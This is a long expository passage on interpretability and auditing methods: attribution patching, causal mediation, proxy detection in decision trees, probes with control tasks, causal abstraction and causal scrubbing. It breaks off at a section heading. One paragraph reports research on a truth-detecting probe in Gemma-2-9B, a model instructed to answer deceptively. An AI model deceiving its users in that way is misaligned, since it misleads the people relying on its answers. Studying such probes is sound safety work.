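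Averaging gradients over many inputs can also hide an effect. If the output is the distance between x + y and 9, its gradient with respect to x + y is −1 below 9 and +1 above. Sums below and above 9 are equally likely, so the average gradient is zero, although replacing x + y at random changes the output 88% of the time. Gradients also depend on the scale of the activation. If a unit stored 10(x + y) and its output weight were a tenth as large, the network would behave the same way, but the unit's gradient would be 0.1 rather than 1, while its influence under replacement would still be 0.933.

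Researchers still use gradients to study language models because there are so many activations to replace. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each activation by multiplying the change in the activation by its gradient. This takes two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that produces all the gradients at once. In the one-variable example, the method estimates no change when the variable goes from 2 to 0, though the true change is −1, and a change of 2 when it goes from 0 to 2, though the true change is 1.

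Kramár and colleagues found that flat regions like this do cause attribution patching to miss important components, especially in attention, where a weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that for a small attention weight α to become large, its attention score has to increase by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that is a large change of about 7. Attribution patching can also fail when a component affects the output by two routes whose effects nearly cancel, because a small error in estimating one effect can bring the total estimate close to zero.

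The errors can be large in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak relationship between estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head was less than a quarter of its true effect, so the head ranked 27th in importance instead of 7th.

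Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the replaced component. They add a correction for how the gradient changes along the way, which moved that head up to 12th. The correction nearly eliminated the error on some tasks, but on factual questions in Google's Gemma-2-9B, it only reduced the error from 61% to 57%. It therefore seems best to use gradients to shortlist components, then actually replace those components. Because testing only the shortlist would miss any important components left off it, Kramár and colleagues also replace random groups of the remaining components.

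### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians have a closely related method called causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has an indirect effect on the disease through the aspirin (the mediator) and a direct effect by every other route. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated parts of a language model as mediators. Unlike researchers in a drug trial, they could run the same case with and without the treatment.

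Take the adder, with x + y as the mediator, and change the input from 1, 2, 3 to 6, 3, 0:

| Effect | Value of x + y | Value of z | Output | Change from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: change everything | 9 | 0 | 9 | +3 |
| Direct: change the input but keep the old mediator | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Indirect: keep the input but use the new mediator | 9 | 3 | 12 | +6 |

We measure the indirect effect by replacing U as before, except that we choose the second input deliberately and record how much the output changes. Kramár and colleagues treat "activation patching", which means replacing activations in a network, as another name for causal mediation analysis.

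The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here, but they don't have to. Suppose the program only checks whether x + y + z is 27. Changing the input from 0, 0, 0 to 9, 9, 9 changes the answer from no to yes. But changing only x + y gives a sum of 18, and changing only z gives 9, so the indirect and direct effects are both zero.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability it gave "she". When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of a unit, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the unit the activation it had for "man". In similar experiments on attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2, replacing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as replacing all of them. The researchers were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects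 roughly added up to the total.

Choosing a pair of inputs that differ in gender makes the result easier to interpret than a random replacement does. But "nurse" and "man" also differ in other ways, and the unit may be responding to one of those differences. For example, only "nurse" names a profession.

### Equal influence, different contents

The two adder networks show what influence leaves out:

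| Unit | What it stores | Average gradient | Influence under random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, unit 1 | x + y | 1 | 0.933 |
| Network A, unit 2 | z | 1 | 0.9 |
| Network A, unit 3 | y | 0 | 0 |
| Network B, unit 1 | x | 1 | 0.9 |
| Network B, unit 2 | y + z | 1 | 0.933 |
| Network B, unit 3 | y | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is the same for both networks. Random replacement distinguishes a single digit from a sum of two, but only because the replacement is less likely to equal the original value when that value is a sum. It gives x + y in network A and y + z in network B the same score. Similarly, a retailer's condition on camping gear could influence who gets an advertisement just as much as a condition on prenatal vitamins. We have to compare the conditions' values with the customers' actual pregnancy status to find out which one carries information about pregnancy.

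## What the intermediate value stands for

Datta and colleagues call an intermediate value a proxy for a fact about a person if each can be inferred from the other. For a perfect proxy, these inferences are never wrong. How the values are labeled doesn't matter, so a condition that is true for exactly the customers who are not pregnant is as good a proxy for pregnancy as one that is true for exactly those who are.

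### Prediction in both directions

The value must predict the fact, and the fact must also predict the value. A customer's full purchase history may reveal that she is pregnant, and it also reveals whether she owns a tent. If predicting in one direction were enough, the history would count as a proxy for pregnancy even in a program that only looks for tents. Datta and colleagues point out that, given enough inputs, we can expect to predict any protected fact from them, so a one-way requirement would exclude most programs produced by machine learning.

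In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues give the example of a zip code whose last digit indicates race. The last digit is a proxy, but the whole code isn't, because knowing someone's race doesn't tell us the other digits. A program makes proxy use of race only if it uses the last digit.

Few real proxies are perfect, so we need a score. Datta and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which they build from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If U is the intermediate value and Z is the protected fact, their association is:

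d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

Here H(U|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about U once we know Z, H(Z|U) is the uncertainty that remains about Z once we know U, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The score is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if U and Z are independent.

Association with x + y distinguishes the two units in the adder networks that had the same influence, 0.933. Unit 1 of network A stores x + y, so its association is 1. Unit 2 of network B stores y + z, and its association with x + y is only 0.03.

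The score falls quickly as a proxy gets worse. Suppose half of all customers are pregnant, and a condition on purchases is wrong equally often in each direction. Its association with pregnancy is 0.36 if it is right for 90% of customers, and 0.10 if it is right for 75%.

A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if it has a split (p₁, U, p₂) in which both the association between the value of p₁ and Z is at least ε and the influence of p₁ is at least δ. (The printed definition applies the association condition to the whole program p, but this must be a mistake for p₁, since the search algorithm checks p₁.)

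### An advertisement that hides its target

To work out both scores for the retailer that disguises its use of pregnancy, we assume that its condition on purchases predicts pregnancy perfectly and is independent of whether customers pay attention to advertisements. We also assume that a customer has a one-half probability of meeting the condition and a one-half probability of paying attention.

| Purchases suggest pregnancy (U) | Attention to advertisements | Advertisement for baby products |
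|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Yes |
| Yes | Low | No |
| No | High | No |
| No | Low | Yes |

Half of the pregnant customers and half of the others get the advertisement, so the output has an association of 0 with pregnancy. The intermediate value U has an association of 1 with it. If we replace U with its value for another random customer, U changes half the time, and the output changes whenever U does. The influence of U is therefore 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no value.

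Attention to advertisements also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with pregnancy is 0. The other retailer's condition, which picks customers by unrelated purchases, has the same two values. Only the disguised condition scores highly on both measures.

The disguise works only if exactly half of the customers pay attention. If 60% did, 60% of pregnant customers would get the advertisement, compared with 40% of the others. An auditor who knew which customers were attentive could also see through it by looking only at them, since in that group the advertisement goes to exactly those who are pregnant.

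Yeom and colleagues describe a similar problem with a racially biased program for predicting crime. Suppose someone "repairs" it by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until both groups have the same average. The outputs now look fair overall, but members whose scores stayed the same are no better off, and the program still computes the original biased score as an intermediate value.

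### Searching for proxies and removing them

Datta and colleagues propose a search algorithm that goes through every possible split of the program, calculates both scores for each, and returns the splits that reach both thresholds. The algorithm is guaranteed to be complete because it tries every split.

That guarantee assumes that the scores are exact, but in practice they come from a sample of people. With hundreds of expressions to test, some will match the protected fact by chance. Datta and colleagues therefore run the search on one part of the data and check the results on another, repeat this with different splits, and keep only the proxies that pass this check often enough.

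The auditor also needs to know the protected fact for each person in the sample. Retailers rarely record pregnancy, so the auditor may have to infer it to check whether the retailer's program does. Datta and colleagues accept this because they hold that privacy depends on what the information is used for as well as who has it.

Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether its use is wrong, and they leave that judgement to people. If the use is unacceptable, a repair algorithm removes it as follows:

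1. List the expressions in and around the proxy, including the proxy itself.
2. For each one, find the constant that could replace it at the least cost to the program's accuracy.
3. Keep the replacements that bring the proxy's association or influence below its threshold, and make the one that preserves the most accuracy.
4. Search again, and repeat until no unacceptable proxies remain.

In the disguised advertisement, for example, we could replace the condition on purchases with "yes", so that the program advertises to everyone who pays attention to advertisements. The repairs have to end, because each one makes the program smaller and replacing the whole proxy with a constant always works.

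To test the repairs, Datta and colleagues trained one decision tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserted the second at random positions in the first. The search found the inserted tree every time, as guaranteed. Repairing the program changed its predictions roughly in proportion to the inserted tree's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed them little.

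### Proxies in real data

Datta and colleagues also trained a decision tree on about 48,000 rows of US census data to predict whether people had a high income. They left out marital status, then searched for proxies for it. The strongest proxy involved a column on family relationships, which was a more detailed version of marital status.

Deleting that column and training again produced a tree whose predictions had little association with marital status, but the search found another proxy inside it, which combined age (31 or under), sex and capital losses (at most $1,882.50). This proxy met the thresholds of 0.1 for both association and influence. Deleting those three columns too could have made the predictions much worse, so the repair algorithm was used instead, and it left most of the tree unchanged.

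The other cases show why it helps to know exactly which expression is the proxy. One decision tree used data from a 1987 survey of Indonesian women to target contraceptive advertisements. It contained a rule about women under 31 with little education and fewer than four children, and this rule was a proxy for religion. But the condition on education alone was more closely associated with religion and had nearly as much influence.

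A decision tree that predicted which Portuguese students would fail a class contained a proxy for alcohol use. The proxy combined little study time with a father's below-average education. Most of its effect came from study time, which is clearly relevant to grades, so Datta and colleagues judged its use acceptable. They would have been more concerned if the proxy had been the father's education.

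Proxies can also combine far more inputs than anyone would check by hand. Yeom and colleagues search for proxies in linear models by treating each variable as an arrow. The arrow's squared length is the variable's variance, and the angle between two arrows shows how closely the variables correlate. A part of the model is a proxy if its arrow is long enough and points closely enough along the line of the protected fact. An optimiser can search for the longest such arrow without trying every combination, and in their tests this took less than a second.

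Yeom and colleagues applied this to a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. The protected fact was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The single input most strongly associated with it had a squared correlation of 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34, so an auditor who checked the inputs one at a time would have missed the strongest proxy.

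### High scores without use

Even so, a high association and a high influence don't show that a program uses the protected fact. A made-up program, not from Datta and colleagues' papers, shows why. Let a and b be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The intermediate program p₁ computes 2a + b, so U is a number from 0 to 3 that stores both flips. The downstream program p₂ returns the remainder when U is divided by 2, which is b.

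U determines a, but knowing a leaves one bit of uncertainty about U. The pair has two bits of uncertainty in total, so the association between U and a is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If we replace U with its value from another random input, b changes half the time, so the influence of U is also 0.5. By the definition, the program has (0.5, 0.5)-proxy use of a, even though changing a never affects the output.

The problem is that U's association with a comes from one part of U and its influence on the output comes from the other. The two-way score helps a little, because U predicts a perfectly and would have scored 1 on a one-way measure. Raising the threshold above 0.5 wouldn't solve the problem, and it would exclude the condition that was right about pregnancy for 90% of customers, which scored 0.36. If a were a string of nine coin flips instead of one, U would have an association of 0.9 with it while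 the output still depended only on b. The definition is safe from this kind of example only when ε is 1, because then U can contain only the protected fact.

Because `a` appears in this program's text, the auditor could then cut it out by itself and find that it has no influence. In a neural network, the same two facts could be mixed together across a thousand activations, with no separate expression for either.

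### Probes and control tasks

Researchers usually look for information in a network with probes, which are small models that predict a quantity from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early influential example. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer, separately from the network, to see how well those activations predicted the right answer. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

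A probe tests prediction in only one direction, from the activations to the fact. A layer with thousands of activations will therefore predict many facts, most of which may have nothing to do with the network's answer.

In the made-up program, a linear probe on *U* predicts *a* perfectly by checking whether *U* is above 1.5. No threshold separates 1 and 3 from 0 and 2, so a linear probe can predict *b* correctly at most 75% of the time. Probe accuracy is misleading here because it is higher for *a*, the flip that the program ignores, than for *b*, the flip that determines the output.

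Another problem is that the probe may have learned to do the task itself. Suppose we train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the probe could learn that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb", even if the network doesn't represent any grammar.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the control task as a check for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as a noun, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it does almost as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is not very informative. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were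 more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Other researchers objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which is not much like the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74% on random labels, only about 20 percentage points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the activations.

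Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to the shortcut that worries them most. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outscored the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

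According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the activations actually encode the property. That may be right, but it doesn't show what the network does with the property afterwards. A probe for *a* in the made-up program would still be perfect, and passing more controls wouldn't show whether the network uses *a*.

### Information that networks store without using

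A trained network can contain information it doesn't use. Parts of the input may pass through a layer without affecting the answer, and a result may remain in the activations after the network last uses it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that decode information and also intervene on it suggest that unused information is common.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. These networks divide a picture into patches, carry a set of activations for each patch from layer to layer, and read the answer from one extra position. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes could decode little about the count from the same patches, yet replacing their activations changed the answer. A researcher who relied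 on probes would therefore have picked the wrong layer. In the middle layers, each patch may have contributed to the total without storing it.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. Linear methods could recover a concept's category in all four models tested. But in Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the directions these methods found often only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

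A probe's success may also fail to show where the information matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to tell navigation problems from logic problems in Chameleon-7B. The probes worked over a wide range of early layers, but intervening had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. In a part of another model, BAGEL, the probes picked out particular layers, but intervening along a single direction at those layers had no effect.

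Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe that had learned to detect truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Earlier work had shown that the probe's overall direction affects behaviour. To find which parts of that direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

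They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random groups changed 1%. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing the shared features changed 12% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. So the features that ranked highly for the probe had some effect, but the probe's ranking was a poor guide to which features had the largest effect.

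Removing the 16 shared features changed the model's answers to 86 of 800 statements from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the model more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues take this to mean that the features carry positive evidence for "True". The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", which isn't quite what we would expect of features labelled "truth" in a model that is meant to give wrong answers.

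### Testing content by its effects

To find out what an intermediate value stands for, we therefore have to predict what will happen when we change it. Suppose someone claims that the made-up program's output depends on a through U. We can test this by changing U from 1 to 3, which changes a but not b. The output stays at 1, so the claim is wrong. The claim that U supplies b, however, correctly predicts the output for all 16 combinations of old and new values.

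This is a more demanding test than influence, which requires only that the output change. If U stands for pregnancy in the disguised advertising program, then giving it the value from a pregnant customer should make the advertisement appear for a customer who is not pregnant and pays attention to advertisements. It should make the advertisement disappear for a customer who is not pregnant and doesn't pay attention. To make these predictions, we have to specify both what U means and what the rest of the program does with it.

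## When a network implements a hypothesised algorithm

A neural network has no labelled expressions to cut out, so researchers who use causal abstraction write a short program, called the high-level model. They then check whether interventions on the network, called the low-level model, have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the program.

A split is already a high-level model. For example, splitting (x + y) + z at x + y gives a causal model with three inputs, one intermediate variable U and one output. No simpler model has an intermediate result to test, because removing U leaves a rule that goes straight from inputs to output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that comparing a network with such a rule only tests the network's behaviour. We can describe longer algorithms by adding variables.

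A high-level model can be wrong about a network even if both produce the same output for every input, unlike a split, which by definition is correct about the program it came from.

### Two descriptions of one system

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses a puzzle about cholesterol to show how a coarse causal model can fail. Doctors used to think total cholesterol in the blood affected the risk of heart disease, but experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising it was harmful. The total combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Suppose one diet raises LDL by 20 points and another raises HDL by 20 points. Both raise the total by 20, but they have opposite effects on the heart, so no rule that predicts heart disease from the total can be right about both diets.

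Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one if two maps connect them in the right way:

- The map τ (tau) turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse model. In the cholesterol example, it adds LDL and HDL.
- The map ω (omega) turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model.

For every allowed intervention, intervening on the detailed model and translating the result with τ must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out on the coarse model. If we heat a gas, for example, we could calculate the new motion of every molecule and work out the temperature and pressure from that. If the coarse model is good, we can reason about temperature and pressure directly and get the same answer.

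Every intervention on the coarse model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that it describes something we could do. If one intervention includes another, as removing two light bulbs includes removing one of them, the translation of the first must include the translation of the second.

### Stricter definitions

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern argue that this definition accepts pairs of models that differ in important ways. A follow-up, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), calls the definition "arguably too flexible".

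One problem is that two models can give the same probabilities even when their causes differ. Let X and N be independent fair coin flips, with N as background noise. In one model, Y is X xor N, so flipping X always flips Y. In another, Y is just N, so X has no effect on it. But in both models, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever we set X to, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern address this by not relying on a single choice of probabilities. If N were always 0, Y would copy X in the first model and stay at 0 in the second.

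The other problem is that researchers can choose ω separately from τ, which can hide differences between the interventions that the two models allow. Beckers and Halpern instead derive ω from τ. An intervention on the detailed model leaves some states possible. If τ translates these into exactly the states that some intervention on the coarse model leaves possible, the two interventions correspond.

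One example is a vote by 99 people in three groups of 33. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. Setting one person's vote to yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33. Setting all 33 votes in a group so that 20 are yes does have one, because it fixes the total at 20. There are about 573 million ways to do this, and the coarse model is right only if they all have the same effect on who wins. They do, because the result depends only on the number of yes votes. If one person's vote counted double, the result could also depend on how that person voted, and the group total would be the wrong variable.

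The coarse model of the vote is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, its value depends only on that cluster, and the high-level model correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on its variables. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful of their definitions in practice.

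They also define strong abstraction, which doesn't require separate clusters, and conjecture that under a few technical conditions every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Requiring separate clusters matters for neural networks because a network can spread two variables across the same units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore first describe the activations in new coordinates, much as the matrix Q turned network A's activations into network B's. Researchers can learn suitable coordinates by training.

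### The alignment map and the central equation

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapt these definitions to neural networks. They leave out probabilities, because they treat a network as a fixed calculation that always gives the same output for the same input. To connect the network to a high-level model, they use an alignment map, which has two parts:

- It assigns each high-level variable its own set of units. No unit belongs to two sets, and some units may belong to none.
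- For each high-level variable, it gives a rule that translates the activations of those units into the variable's value.

For network A, the alignment map assigns unit 1 to S₁ and unit 2 to w, and leaves out unit 3. The translation rules leave the numbers unchanged. If unit 1 stored 10(x + y) instead, the rule for S₁ would divide by 10.

Together, the translation rules make up τ, and we can work out ω from τ as before. Let L be the network and H the high-level model, and let solve(L, i) be the values of all the network's variables after the intervention i. The central equation is:

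τ(solve(L, i)) = solve(H, ω(i))

In words, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Suppose we run network A on 1, 2, 3 and set unit 1 to 9:

| Route | S₁ | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set unit 1 to 9 in the network, then translate | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Translate to "set S₁ to 9", then run the high-level model | 9 | 3 | 12 |

If the equation holds for every intervention that has a counterpart, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment map. Researchers mean this when they say the network implements the algorithm.

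Researchers still disagree about which definition of abstraction to use when. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that many existing definitions impose the same equation but differ in which interventions must satisfy it. The paper also separates claims about parts, such as "replacing S₁ corresponds to replacing unit 1", from claims about values, such as "setting S₁ to 9 corresponds to setting unit 1 to 9". Most definitions use values, but Lorenz and Tull consider the claims about parts more fundamental. Once we know which parts correspond, we can fill in numbers to get the claims about values. Starting from the values is harder because many low-level interventions can correspond to one high-level intervention, as with the 573 million ways of getting 20 yes votes.

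### An algorithm that is right on every input but fails

An alignment map can simplify a network by leaving out units, grouping units together and treating different activations as the same value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate all three with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. The first unit computes a − b and the second computes b − a, and both replace negative results with zero. The third unit computes a + b, and the output is half the sum of the three units. If a is 7 and b is 4, the units have values 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7.

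A simplified, high-level model of this network leaves out the third unit, groups the first two, and reduces that pair to a yes-or-no variable that records whether a is at least as large as b. The model outputs a if the variable is yes and b if it is no, which gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. It is presented as a constructive abstraction of the network.

But it doesn't satisfy the central equation. Suppose we run the network on 4 and 7, but set the first two units to 3 and 0, their activations when the inputs are 7 and 4. This changes the high-level variable from "no" to "yes", so the high-level model outputs a, which is 4. The network still outputs 7, which is half of 3 + 0 + 11.

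The network depends on how far apart the two numbers are, not on which is larger, so the yes-or-no variable treated activations as equivalent even though the rest of the network responds to them differently. A model that does satisfy the equation has an intermediate variable D, the absolute difference between the two numbers, and outputs (a + b + D)/2. We get D by adding the activations of the first two units.

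### Interchange interventions

To check the central equation directly, we would have to write a translation rule for every part of the network we test, which would be hard for a part with a thousand activations. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using the same two inputs in the network and the high-level model.

The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues explains the method using the three-digit adder. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. To test whether some part of the network stores S₁ = x + y, we do the following:

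1. Run the high-level model on the source and record S₁, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but replace S₁ with 9. The output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the part we are testing.
4. Run the network on the base, replace that part's activations with the recorded ones, and let everything downstream recompute.
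5. Check whether the network outputs 12.

We only need to check that whatever the network produces for 4 and 5 has the effect a 9 should have, which we can do without knowing how it represents 9.

In network A, unit 1 changes from 3 to 9, and the output is 12. In network B, units 1 and 3 become 4 and 5, unit 2 remains 5, and the output is 9. When the source is 6, 3, 0, whose first two digits also add up to 9, network B outputs 11. If the units we replaced in network B supplied only x + y to the rest of the network, both sources would produce the same output.

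Sometimes we can reject an alignment without replacing anything. Suppose we claim that unit 2 of network B stores w = z. Its activation is 5 on both the input 1, 2, 3, where w is 3, and the input 1, 0, 5, where w is 5. No rule can translate the same activation into both 3 and 5. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that in such a case the network doesn't implement the algorithm under that alignment.

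### Passing the test on every pair

The adder has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source. If the network gives the predicted output for all of them, then for every value of x + y, some activation of the tested part has the right effect, whatever z is. If x + y is the high-level model's only intermediate variable, these pairs cover everything we need to check except activations that no input produces.

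A part can get a perfect result and still contain other information. Suppose a network C has x + y + z/100 in unit 1 and z in unit 2, and drops the fraction from unit 1 before adding the two. A probe could read z from unit 1, but replacing that unit changes only the x + y that the output receives. Network C passes on every pair, as it should, because it doesn't use the z in unit 1.

Lorenz and Tull define a stricter, "mechanism-level" abstraction, which requires each rule in the algorithm to match a piece of the network that uses only the corresponding inputs. Network C would fail this requirement because no piece of it computes unit 1 from just x and y. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter standard.

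If the high-level model has two intermediate variables, testing each separately isn't enough, because a network can pass both tests and still fail when we replace both values at once. The 2021 paper suggests that testing S₁ and w one at a time is enough for the adder. But suppose a network keeps a spare copy of each value and outputs the sum of the main copies, or 0 if both differ from their spares. If we replace only one main copy, the output always matches the high-level model's prediction. If we run the network on 1, 2, 3 and replace both main copies, taking S₁ from 4, 5, 6 and w from 7, 8, 9, the high-level model predicts 9 + 9 = 18 but the network outputs 0.

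The later account therefore allows several sources at once. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand that compares two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has an intermediate variable for each pair. With three possible shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 replacements for each variable alone and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. The network gave the predicted output for all of them. For larger networks, researchers can test only a sample of replacements, and they usually report the share that give the predicted output.

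The test also compares only outputs, whereas the central equation covers every high-level variable. Suppose we add a variable V = x × y to the adder's high-level model, let nothing depend on it, and align it with unit 3 of network A. Replacing unit 3 never changes the output, just as the high-level model predicts, so the claim passes the test. But unit 3 stores only y. When y is 2, the unit's activation is always 2, but V could be 2 or 14, depending on x. The claim therefore fails the full definition. In practice, we should distrust any high-level variable that hardly affects the output.

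Interchange interventions insert only activations that some input produces, so they also leave out many possible interventions. We could set unit 1 of network A to 4.5 or −3, but no source produces those values. Even more settings are left out for groups of units. In the network that finds the larger number, at least one of the first two units is always zero, so no source can set them to 3 and 2. Lorenz and Tull call what these tests can establish "interchange abstraction", and show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to activations that inputs produce.

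This restriction seems reasonable if we want to explain how the network handles its usual inputs, since −3 doesn't correspond to any value of x + y in the high-level model. But even with a perfect result, we wouldn't know what happens if someone edits the activations in some other way, and a different algorithm might also pass with a different alignment map.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a related test called causal scrubbing. It starts from a high-level model and a claim about which parts of the network correspond to the model's variables. It then replaces activations in ways that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true, and checks whether the network still performs as well as before, instead of predicting how the output will change.

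Suppose the hypothesis for network A is that unit 1 stores x + y, unit 2 stores z, and unit 3 is irrelevant. For the input (1, 2, 3), x + y is 3, so we can take unit 1 from any other input where x + y is 3, such as (3, 0, 8). We can take unit 2 from any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3), and unit 3 from any input at all. The output is still 3 + 3 = 6. If we test the same algorithm on network B, this time with the hypothesis that units 1 and 3 store x + y, the same two source inputs set unit 1 to 3 and unit 2 to 10. The output is 13 instead of 6, so the hypothesis fails.

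The full method works backwards from the output to the inputs and chooses new sources as it goes. If a unit feeds into two later units, each can receive a different value from it. A single run can therefore mix more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
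| Parts replaced | Those aligned with the chosen variables | All parts, including those the hypothesis treats as irrelevant |
| Replacement values | From any source, so a variable's value can change | From sources that keep each variable's value the same, or from random inputs for irrelevant parts |
| Expected result | The output that the high-level model predicts | The same performance as before |
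| Tolerates | Parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out | Claims that a part stores more than it does |

These differences can lead to opposite results. For example, we might hypothesise that unit 1 of network A stores x + y and that the output is this sum plus z, without specifying how z reaches the output. This hypothesis corresponds to the split at x + y and passes every interchange intervention. But causal scrubbing gives unit 2 a random value because the hypothesis doesn't include that unit, so the output is usually wrong. The hypothesis passes causal scrubbing only if we add that unit 2 stores z.

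Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis that interchange interventions reject. Suppose we hypothesise that units 1 and 2 of network A each store all three digits, and that the output is the average of the two totals. This gives the right answer on every input, but unit 1 can't store all three digits, since it has the same activation for 1, 2, 3 and 3, 0, 8. Causal scrubbing can replace either unit's activation only with one from an input with the same three digits, which is the same input, so the output doesn't change and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention can run the network on 1, 2, 3 with unit 1's activation taken from 4, 5, 6. The hypothesis then predicts 10.5, the average of 15 and 6, but the network outputs 12.

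Causal scrubbing, as Redwood published it, also compares average performance, so errors on different inputs can cancel out, much as the probabilities did in the coin example. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues add that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, so it doesn't match interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network. Interchange interventions therefore test more directly whether a network uses x + y, while causal scrubbing is better at revealing that a hypothesis omits something the network needs.

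## Finding where a network stores a variable

Before running an interchange intervention, we must choose which activations to replace. Network A has only three hidden units, so we could try all seven possible groups. But a layer of 32 units has about 600 million groups of 16. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated that testing them all on one small network would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years.

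Even that search could miss the variable, because it considers only neuron-aligned maps, which give each variable its own group of units (neurons). A distributed map instead gives each variable its own directions in the layer. Each direction is a weighted combination of units, so two variables can share the same units.

### A true hypothesis that fails unit by unit

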